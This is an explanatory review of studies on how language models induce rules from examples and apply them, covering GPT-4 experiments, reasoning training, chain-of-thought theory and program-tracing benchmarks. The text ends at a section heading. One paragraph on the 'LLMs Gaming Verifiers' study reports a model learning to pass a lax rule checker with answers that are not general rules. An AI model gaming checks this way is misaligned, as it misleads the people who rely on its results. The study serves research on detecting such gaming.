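# Rule induction and rule application in reasoning-trained language models

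## Rule induction, rule application and the gap reported in 2023

Rule induction means working out a general rule from examples. Rule application means using a rule, whether given or induced, to get the right result on a new case. A person who has worked out the rule behind a pattern can normally continue the pattern, but this is not always true of large language models. In 2023 researchers found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could often state the rule behind a set of examples and then fail to apply it to a new case. Since late 2024 AI companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which raises the question of whether the gap between induction and application has narrowed.

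A small puzzle helps to keep the terms apart. Each list on the left turns into the list on its right:

- [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7]
- [5, 2, 4] → [6, 6, 4]
- [8, 1, 0] → [1, 1, 0]

One rule turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. It replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, and leaves the last number unchanged. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *MIRAGE* to illustrate a large set of similar machine-generated puzzles.

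Induction is spotting that each new number is the sum of the second and third numbers. Rule articulation is the separate ability to put that rule into words or code that someone else could follow. Application is adding 4 and 7 and writing the result in the right two places. Any of these can fail while the others succeed. A solver may see the pattern but describe it badly, or describe it correctly and then write [11, 4, 7]. A solver can also reach [11, 11, 7] without a general rule, by noticing that [3, 4, 7] is almost the same as [3, 3, 7] and raising the new numbers in the known answer by one.

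The examples must also single out the intended rule, a condition researchers call identifiability. The first line fits both "add the first and third numbers" and "add the second and third", since both give 10. The second line rules out adding the first and third, because 5 plus 4 is 9 and the output is 6. When the examples fit more than one rule, a model may lose marks for a sensible rule that the experimenter didn't intend.

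Terminology varies between papers. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) follows the philosopher Charles Peirce, for whom abduction forms a hypothesis, deduction derives its consequences and induction tests those consequences against new observations. Most experimental papers use "induction" for what Peirce called abduction, and many call the application step "deduction". When a model has the right rule more often than it gets the right result from it, the difference is called the induction–application gap.

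### GPT-4 and its own rules

The best-known report of the gap is *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* by Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-4 on four collections of puzzles, in which each task had one hidden rule.

| Dataset | What the rule does | Tasks | Examples shown per task | Test items per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Says which objects switch on a light | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| MiniSCAN | Translates phrases of made-up words into sequences of colour names | 100 | 14 | 10 |
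| List Functions | Turns one list of numbers into another | 250 | 8 | 8 |
| MiniARC | Transforms a 5×5 grid of coloured cells | 130 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 read the examples and proposed up to five candidate rules. A program ran each candidate on the examples and selected the one that reproduced the most of them. GPT-4 then received a list of the examples on which the selected rule had failed, with the expected and actual outputs side by side, and wrote new candidates. The loop stopped when a rule reproduced every example, or after three rounds.

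A rule in this set-up is only a piece of text, and text cannot act on an input. Something has to read it and carry it out. Qiu and colleagues write this as

y′ = I(h)(x)

where h is the rule that the model wrote, x is a new input and y′ is the resulting answer. The interpreter I turns the text h into a function, I(h), and that function takes x and returns y′. On ACRE the interpreter is a short program that checks whether any of the objects present is on the model's list of triggers. On MiniSCAN it is a parser, a program that reads grammar rules. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 first translates its own English sentence into Python code, and the computer runs the code. The interpreter never sees the original examples, so the rule must contain everything needed to answer.

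In the central experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept h and x the same and changed I. They replaced the parser or the Python code with GPT-4 itself, which they gave the rule and the new input and asked for the output. This own-rule test checks whether a model's answers follow the rule that the model proposed.

They scored the results in two ways. Raw accuracy is the average share of test items with a correct output, and task accuracy is the share of tasks on which every test item has a correct output. The table gives both as percentages, with raw accuracy first. For comparison, the direct-answer column shows how GPT-4 scored when it saw the examples and answered without stating a rule.

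| Dataset | Direct answers | Own rule, run by a program | Own rule, applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

The paper became known for its MiniSCAN result. GPT-4's grammars completely solved 85% of the tasks when a parser applied them, but 0% when GPT-4 applied them itself.

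The collapse on MiniSCAN is real, but it looks larger than it is because a task counts as solved only if all ten items are right. A model that got each item right 67.6% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would solve only about 2% of tasks. Per-item accuracy fell from 93.3% to 67.6%, which is a serious loss but far from total failure. A program, by contrast, applies a correct grammar correctly every time, so its errors are concentrated in the tasks where the grammar was wrong. Outside MiniSCAN, per-item accuracy fell by about five to eight points, although on MiniARC that was more than two fifths of an already low score.

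Rule application also takes the most work in MiniSCAN. In an example from the paper's prompts, one rule turns the word "siun" into BLUE and another turns any phrase followed by "mcneilt" into three copies of that phrase's translation, so "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. Each rule has a priority number that determines which rule is applied first. In longer phrases the rules nest, and the solver has to keep track of several unfinished translations at once.

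Earlier work had already shown that language models struggle with symbolic tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they do not claim a model should perform as well as a symbolic interpreter. They argue from the size of the gap, which they take as a strong sign that something is wrong. They also contrast GPT-4 with people, who they say can use a rule once they have found it. This claim about people is an intuition. Their human participants wrote and judged rules for List Functions and MiniARC, but were not asked to apply a MiniSCAN grammar by hand. They acknowledge that their human studies do not cover all the experiments they ran on models.

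Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step whether or not it was trained to, did not close the gap. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the application prompt left task accuracy at zero on MiniSCAN and lowered it from 47% to 25% on ACRE. Taking a majority vote over five answers also made little difference. Other models besides GPT-4 also showed the gap. Per-item accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from 41.2% to 4.0% when Anthropic's Claude 2 applied its own rules, and from 29.3% to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 did.

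On List Functions, almost two fifths of the tasks ended with a rule that failed at least one test item even when Python ran it, so the rules were less impressive than the paper's phrase for these models, "phenomenal hypothesis proposers", might suggest. GPT-4 tended to revise a failing rule by adding an exception, which could not fix a rule whose basic idea was wrong, and it seldom started afresh. In one case its first rule was to remove the value 2 from the list, and its revision was to remove the value 6 if present and otherwise the 2.

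### Other early results, and a disagreement

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. One of their tasks was addition in unusual number bases. In base 8, for example, which has no digits 8 or 9, 76 + 76 is 174. To test application, they told the model the base and asked for the sum, with no examples. This is a given-rule test, which states the rule and asks the model only to apply it. To test induction, they showed the model eight sums without naming the base and asked for a Python function that would do such sums. Python then ran the function, so the model did not apply the rule itself.

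| Accuracy on two-digit addition (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told the base, gives the sum | 60.0 | 69.7 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, shown eight sums, gives the sum | 25.5 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4, shown eight sums, writes a program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, told the base, gives the sum | 71.0 | 18.5 | 99.6 | 33.4 | 86.8 |
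| Claude 3 Sonnet, shown eight sums, writes a program | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |

GPT-4 always wrote a correct program from eight example sums, but in bases other than 10 it got only 55% to 82% of sums right when told the base. An experimenter who showed it the examples and marked only its answers, as in the second row, would have found 25.5% correct in base 8. They might have concluded that GPT-4 could not find the rule, even though it could write a correct program from the same eight sums. Cheng and colleagues also had Python and GPT-3.5 run the same correct code on the same questions. Python got every sum right, while GPT-3.5 got 39.8% right in base 8 and 15.2% in base 11.

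It is unclear how far this generalises. In base 8, Claude 3 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, applying a stated base fairly well but never inducing the right one. The task setup also made perfect induction easier for GPT-4, because only one rule fit the examples and the prompt said that the hidden rule was a number base, which removed most of the search. Converting between bases is also a common programming exercise, so GPT-4's training data probably included a good deal of code for it and very little base-9 addition worked by hand.

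Some of the failures of "application" seem to come from the prompt. In a task about placing furniture in a room, GPT-4 scored 11.9% with the ordinary compass directions and no examples, and 100% with eight worked examples. The prompt without examples gave the room's size and each object's direction, but not how far the object was in that direction. The examples supplied this missing part of the rule. The study also left out chain-of-thought prompting, on the grounds that it is a technique for improving deduction.

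A study from the same months as Qiu and colleagues' suggests that models fail mainly because they get the rule wrong. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) manually examined the errors that models made with chain-of-thought prompting on two tasks. Wrong rules accounted for 65% of the errors on a kinship task and 81% on addition in base 16. Adding a library of rules to the prompt raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 57.4% to 78.4% on addition in bases other than ten, and from 50.6% to 64.3% on kinship. By "rule" they mean a reusable intermediate step, such as how two family relations combine into a third. Their baseline models had to recall such steps or make them up, which is a different task from inferring one rule from a few given examples. Even so, the result shows that a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which step went wrong.

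Li and colleagues found the reverse of the gap. They gave models five examples of a hidden rule and asked separately for the rule and for the output on a new input. Rule accuracy is the share of problems on which the stated rule is correct. Output accuracy is the share on which the final answer is correct, regardless of the rule the model would have stated. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4 stated the right rule on 47% of problems and gave the right answer on 68%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% and 79%. Output accuracy was also higher for almost every other combination of model, list length and format, with a few exceptions such as GPT-4 on lists of eight numbers (46% for rules, 42% for answers).

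Their explanation is the nudging trick from the opening puzzle. They defined the distance between two inputs as the largest difference at any one position, so that [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are at distance 1, and varied how close the examples were to the test input. If a model is following a rule, its accuracy should not depend on this distance. On lists of five numbers, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 66% of problems correctly with randomly chosen examples, 84% with only close examples, and 49% with only examples that were distant at every position. When GPT-4o answered correctly with close examples, it was also right on over 90% of other inputs within distance 1 of the test input, but on a much smaller share of inputs drawn from the whole range.

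Models may get more answers than rules right partly because a rule has to be right for every input and an answer for only one. Someone who wrongly believes that the opening puzzle adds the first and third numbers will still get [4, 4, 7] right. Li and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by corrupting one example out of three, and found that accuracy fell by similar proportions on both questions (for GPT-4o, from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on answers). This shows that both questions depend on the examples, but not that they are equally hard.

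GPT-4 was better at inducing rules than at applying them in the study by Qiu and colleagues, but better at giving correct answers than at inducing rules in the study by Li and colleagues. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the difference must come from something other than the model. Their prompts differed. In Qiu and colleagues' own-rule test, GPT-4 had its rule but no examples, while in Li and colleagues' answer test it had examples but no rule, and could base its answer on the most similar example.

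Two details in the data support this reading. When Qiu and colleagues had Python run GPT-4's first, unrevised rules on List Functions, raw accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 65.1% when GPT-4 answered directly from the examples. Their figures for lists therefore show the pattern that Li and colleagues later described. Reversing it took both several candidate rules and repeated feedback from a program. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o had to state a rule and answer from it. Its output accuracy on lists fell from 76% to 56% while its rule accuracy stayed at 46%, so the gap between the two shrank from 30 points to 10.

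The two findings are therefore compatible, and only the own-rule test directly measures the gap between induction and application. When the examples are in view, a model can produce the correct output without applying the rule. He and Chen make the same criticism of benchmarks in which a good prediction is taken as evidence of a good hypothesis, since memory or luck can also produce a good prediction.

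### Reasoning training

The models in these studies answered at once or, at most, wrote out some steps because a prompt told them to. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out its steps without being prompted. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company improved the chain of thought that o1 writes before it answers by using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was not working. Its accuracy rose with the amount of training and with the time it spent thinking on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

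In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. That trick asks a model to reason in its prompt, whereas a reasoning-trained model has learned, largely by reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, to write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Many later models let the user switch between a thinking mode, which writes a trace, and a direct mode without one.

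Simply prompting models to reason step by step produced poor results. Besides the null result of Qiu and colleagues, He and Chen report a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which chain-of-thought prompting did not directly improve rule application, although fine-tuning (further training) on correct worked solutions did. On list tasks, Li and colleagues found that this prompting raised GPT-4o's rule accuracy only from 46% to 50% and lowered its output accuracy from 76% to 57%. They did not test o1 because of limits on how often they could query it.

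There is reason to expect training to improve rule application. Applying a nested MiniSCAN grammar takes many small steps, any of which can go wrong, and catching wrong steps is one of the habits OpenAI describes. Induction could also improve, because a model that reasons before answering can propose a rule, try it on the examples and revise it within one trace. This is the loop Qiu and colleagues used, except that the model applies the rules itself instead of relying on a separate interpreter. They tested a version of this on GPT-4. On MiniSCAN it scored 46.3% per item, below the 61.7% for direct answers, and solved no task completely. A model must apply a candidate rule reliably to test it reliably, so if training improves application, it may also improve induction.

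### Why "narrowing" is ambiguous

Suppose that two models attempt the same 100 problems. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| States the right rule | 80 | 60 |
| States the right rule and applies it correctly | 45 | 51 |
| Application given the right rule | 56% | 85% |

If B is the newer model, the last row shows that the gap has narrowed sharply. The number of problems on which the model finds the right rule but fails to get the right result from it has fallen from 35 to 9. Most of that drop comes from B finding the right rule on 20 fewer problems than A. The number of problems on which both steps succeed has risen only from 45 to 51. A would be the better choice for someone who wants a model to explain patterns in data and has a computer to run the rules.

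Even the rise from 56% to 85% may overstate how much better B applies rules, because the two percentages cover different sets of problems and the rules B failed to find may have been harder to apply. Suppose B's 60 problems are all among A's 80, and the 20 it missed are ones where A stated the rule but misapplied it. On the 60 problems where both models found the rule, A would have applied it correctly 45 times, or 75%. Of the 29-point gain, 19 points would then come from the change in the set of problems and only 10 from better application.

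Output accuracy alone cannot show whether a model found the right rule and applied it. If A also got 25 answers right without the right rule, by relying on nearby examples, and B got 5 that way, A would score 70 and B 56, and a test that marked only final answers would make the newer model look worse. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to record for each problem whether the rule was right and whether the answer followed from it, or give both models the same correct rules and compare only how they apply them.

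## What theory predicts about step-by-step reasoning

Theory gives a clear reason why written reasoning should help a model apply a rule. The case that it helps a model induce a rule is weaker, and one theoretical model predicts that too much reasoning does harm.

### Why written steps should help with application

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that sends its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it writes a token.

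Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can use that intermediate result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute any function that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) with T gates can compute. In the proof's construction, each step computes one gate. The model looks up the gate's inputs in the problem or the earlier steps and writes down the output.

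Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Models that wrote down the running result after each shuffle did well. To test whether the written results helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the same results without feeding them back in as input. These models did worse, especially when they had few layers.

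The number of steps matters too. The table follows a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Every row assumes that numerical precision grows slowly with the input length n, but the rows differ slightly in how they model attention.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
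| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A handful of steps adds nothing in this sense because there are so few possible short notes that a parallel circuit could try them all at once. The number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem, which is one reason to expect more from long reasoning traces than from a few sentences of explanation. Further steps keep adding power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). Their proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, whereas the claim that long sequences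 of shuffles can't be worked out without written steps depends on one that most researchers believe.

These theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, but a MiniSCAN phrase is only a few words long, and a large model may have enough layers to translate some phrases directly. The theorems also show what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) make this caveat in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* and suggest studying whether reinforcement learning helps models use the extra power. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step, for example, did not fix its poor performance on MiniSCAN.

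*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a step-by-step procedure, at least in a very simple setting. A one-layer transformer sees two chains of arrows in scrambled order, plus a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain it starts on. The reward depends only on the final answer. Training leads the model to follow the chain one arrow at a time, and this procedure also works on chains longer than those in training. This result holds only if enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. Without these easy examples, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

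### How errors compound

Having enough steps is no use if the steps are unreliable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the answer. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find how long a procedure can be before the chance of success falls to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

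n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 693 |

People have often used this calculation to argue that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same calculation, improving accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can make the procedure a model has an even chance of completing ten times longer. A test of single steps would hardly detect such an improvement.

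The induction–application gap therefore depends heavily on how many steps the rule takes to apply. A model that always finds the right rule but applies it with 99% accuracy per step would show a gap of 5 points on five-step rules and 63 points on hundred-step rules. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would cut the second gap to about 10 points. So two studies of the same pair of models could disagree about how much the gap had narrowed because one used longer procedures.

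Real errors are not independent. If a model makes no mistakes on half of the problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step problems instead of the 37% expected with independent errors. One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models without a thinking mode made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes.

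Self-correction changes the calculation more. If a model catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors and never spoils a correct step, 99% accuracy per step becomes 99.9%, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second. But checking has a cost if it sometimes changes a correct step to a wrong one. Let c be the chance of repairing a wrong step and f the chance of spoiling a right one. Accuracy per step becomes

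p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If a model gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) and checking fixes 90% of the wrong ones (c = 0.9), checking helps only if it spoils less than about 0.9% of the correct ones (f), because there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one. This may partly explain why prompting a model to think step by step does less than training that rewards successful corrections.

### Why induction may gain less

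A model that is given a rule can apply it to an input by following a procedure, but a model that is given only examples has to search for a rule h for which h(x) = y in every example. The examples don't show which rule to try first, and the number of candidates grows very fast with the length of the rule. If a rule is a sequence of operations drawn from a set of ten, there are 100,000 rules of length five and ten million of length seven. Extra steps let a model try more candidates, but no realistic trace could include them all, so the model depends on good guesses about which rules are likely.

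More computation also can't determine which rule the experimenter had in mind when several fit, as they do after the first line of the opening puzzle. To choose between them, a model needs another example or a sense of which rules people tend to use. It may pick up that sense from human text.

Better rule application should still help somewhat when a model tests its candidate rules. Suppose it tries the correct rule on eight examples, each taking ten steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets all 80 steps right only 45% of the time, so it will often reject a correct rule because of its own mistake. At 99.9%, it gets them all right 92% of the time. But if the correct rule is among the candidates on only half of the problems, even perfect testing cannot raise rule accuracy above 50%.

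### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Much reasoning training rewards only the final answer, so it pushes directly towards correct outputs and only indirectly towards correct rules. A model can state a wrong rule and still get full reward if that rule happens to give the right output, while a model that states the right rule but misapplies it gets no reward.

The indirect pressure may still be strong. Over many problems, right rules earn more reward than wrong ones, which fail on some inputs. Wen and colleagues (2025) defend a general version of this view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that rewarding correct answers also promotes correct reasoning. The argument assumes that the model gets its answer from the reasoning it writes. If it gets the answer another way, such as by adjusting the output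 of a similar example, the reward puts no pressure on the stated rule.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this assumption by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers. They measured how much the reasoning affected the model's answer by cutting each trace off at successive points. They also tested whether the trace was sufficient on its own by giving it to a second model, with and without the question, and checking whether the two answers matched. Training raised accuracy, but the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 of the 40 tasks and became less sufficient on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures were low after training, models trained to answer without any reasoning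 did about as well or better.

This suggests that the two views apply to different tasks. If a task can't be solved without written steps, as with the chains of arrows, rewarding correct answers should favour steps that solve it, but if there is a shortcut, the steps can end up having no effect on the answer. Applying a long rule usually requires written steps, while a puzzle that shows examples close to the test input often has a shortcut. Even when the steps are needed, the reward doesn't favour a single method. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that a transformer that moves back and forth along the right chain, usually backwards, can earn almost the same reward as one that goes straight to the end.

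Rewarding the rule itself does not fully solve the problem either, because a program has to decide whether the rule is right. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to write a general rule for the labels. If the program only checks that the rule gives the right label for each example, a list of the examples and their labels also passes. When they trained a model with this check, it increasingly produced answers that passed without being general rules. Training a second copy of the model with a stricter check, which renamed the objects before testing the rule, prevented this.

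### A model in which longer reasoning hurts

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, arguing that reasoning can make induction worse. They offer a mathematical model to explain why reasoning-trained models did worse than others at working out hidden rules in the paper's game experiments.

The model treats the right answer as a point y* and the language model's current belief as another point, m. At each step the language model poses a sub-question and gets some evidence g from trying to answer it:

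g_k = α_k(y* − m_{k−1}) + ε_k

Here α measures how well the sub-question is aimed, from 1 (straight at the truth) to −1 (directly away from it), and ε is random noise with variance σ². The belief then moves by a fraction γ of the evidence, where γ is between 0 and 1. Writing e for the distance between the belief and the truth gives

e_k = (1 − γ_kα_k)e_{k−1} − γ_kε_k

Jin and colleagues derive three types of failure from this equation. In a breakdown error, α is near zero or negative, so the sub-question leaves the error unchanged or increases it. In a solving error, the sub-question is good, but the noise ε makes the answer wrong. A summary error comes from stopping after the wrong number of steps. In practice, they use this last term differently. In their example of a summary error, a model correctly works out that a chess piece ends its move with a diagonal shift, then writes "vertical"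 in its final rule. The model failed to state what it had worked out, and the equation can't represent that failure because it assumes that the final answer is the belief itself.

Their main theorem is that the expected squared error falls as the number of steps increases, up to some best length, and then rises. They split the error into a part left over from the starting belief, which shrinks with each step; a part from accumulated noise, which grows; and a term Δ(N) for variation in how well the sub-questions are aimed.

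The theorem doesn't follow from the equation. If γ and α are constant and Δ(N) is zero, squaring the equation and averaging over the noise gives

E_{k+1} = (1 − γα)²E_k + γ²σ²

where E_k is the expected squared error after k steps. Each change in E is (1 − γα)² times the one before. This factor is positive, so every change has the same sign and the curve can never turn. Take a starting error of 1, with γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.2. Each step multiplies the error by 0.36 and adds 0.05, as in the first row below.

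| Expected squared error after | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant aim, no extra term | 1.000 | 0.410 | 0.198 | 0.121 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| The same, plus 0.03 per step | 1.000 | 0.440 | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
| Aim varies at random | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

In the first row the error falls towards a floor of 0.078 and never rises. The paper's formula for the best length gives three steps for these numbers, but the error is lower after four. The proof mistakenly treats accumulated noise as unbounded, although a remark a few lines later correctly gives it a finite bound. The derivation of the best length has a similar mistake. It relies on the slope changing sign at some point, but the bracket that determines the sign doesn't contain the number of steps.

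The U-shape therefore depends on Δ(N). If Δ(N) grows by 0.03 with each step, the error is U-shaped, with its lowest point at three steps. But the theorem assumes without proof that Δ(N) never decreases. The later conference version, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, states that α varies independently from step to step, which is enough to calculate Δ(N). The last row of the table shows the error when nine sub-questions in ten are perfectly aimed and one in ten points exactly the wrong way, which keeps the average at 0.8. The error is higher than with constant aim, but it still falls steadily to a floor. Δ(N), the difference between this row and the constant-aim row, shrinks from 0.09 after one step to 0.03 after four.

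Longer reasoning could still hurt for reasons that the theoretical model leaves out. One bad sub-question might lead to another, or a language model might run out of useful questions and start asking misleading ones. Either could make the error start to rise. These are claims about how language models behave, so they need to be tested with experiments.

The model is also an odd fit for induction, because it lets a belief approach the truth gradually. No rule lies halfway between "add the first and third numbers" and "add the second and third". GPT-4's small revisions could not fix a rule based on the wrong idea.

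## Experiments that give the model the rule

Giving the model the rule is the most direct way to test whether reasoning training has improved rule application, because the model doesn't have to induce the rule first. The rules in these experiments range from short computer programs to university expense policies, and the benefit of reasoning also varies widely.

### Tracing simple programs

A computer program is a rule that specifies exactly what to do at each step. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) generated small Python functions and asked 20 models to execute them step by step. The functions contain only addition, subtraction, equality tests, branches, loops, and operations that add an item to a list or remove one. For each step, the model writes which line runs and the new value of any variable that the line changes. A correct log has 126 steps on average, and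 a model gets credit only if every step matches.

OpenAI's o1 wrote a perfect log 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning-trained model, and 76.4% for GPT-4o. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning first is more informative, because nothing else changes.

| Perfect logs (%) | Direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.1 | 95.1 |
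| QwQ-32B | 23.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.3 | 80.4 |

These models write out every step even in direct mode, because the log is the answer. Thinking mode adds a draft in which the model can work through the program and correct itself before answering. This reduced the share of flawed logs from 13.9% to 4.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. By the pⁿ formula, its error rate fell from roughly 1.2 to 0.4 errors per thousand steps.

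The drops for the other two models exaggerate the effect, because Sun and colleagues turned thinking off by starting each reply with the opening words of an answer, and the models had not been trained to answer that way. A fairer baseline is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, which scored 50.4%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces, scored 30 points higher than this baseline when it wrote a trace and 5 points lower when it didn't. Whatever it had learned about applying rules therefore helped only when it wrote out its reasoning.

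There were exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini, also reasoning-trained, scored 60.6%, well below GPT-4o. It often left out steps, typically the final check of a loop's condition, although the examples in the prompt included that step. Leaving it out doesn't change any variable, so part of o3-mini's low score comes from incomplete logs rather than from misunderstanding the program. The smallest distilled model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than its ordinary counterpart (3.8% against 11.3%) because it often failed to stop reasoning and answer.

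The prompt also contained four correct logs of the same program running on other inputs, which a model could partly imitate. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with logs of different programs, accuracy fell for both models they tried, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell more with thinking off than on. The main results therefore slightly overstate how well all the models follow the program, probably most for those in direct mode.

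### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a procedure without branches or loops. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. It then names some of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" −40, the total after both is −28. The list supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the order of the words supplies the plan, so the task tests only whether the model can carry out the plan.

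In one experiment, the models received one word per conversation turn and replied with the new total, without reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

To find out why accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the invented answers were all correct, the largest direct-mode models were nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of their decline. These models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did equally well regardless of that share, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

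Thinking models may be protected from their earlier mistakes mainly because they ignore their previous answers, rather than because they notice and repair the mistakes. In their traces, they didn't refer back to those answers at all. Deleting the earlier history also helped direct-mode models, while chain-of-thought prompting and asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Ignoring earlier answers works here because the total can be recomputed from the words. A task whose current state exists only in the model's earlier answers would be a harder test.

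A second experiment named many words at once to find the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table converts this length into accuracy per step using the pⁿ formula, which assumes independent errors.

| Model | Mode | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | under 4 | below 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thinking | over 100 | above 99.7% |
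| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | Thinking | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | Thinking | 2,176 | 99.99% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the first two rows nearly isolate the effect of reasoning training and the traces it produces. No model in direct mode managed more than six steps, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Direct mode here means giving the total with no working, unlike in the program-tracing test, and the difference is correspondingly larger. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step also let it do longer sums, but reasoning-trained models went further. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly.

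The theorems about serial computation do not explain why direct mode fails so early. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so a transformer of fixed depth could add far more than six numbers. These models evidently haven't learned to do this. If a future model does, the task will no longer show how much written steps contribute.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

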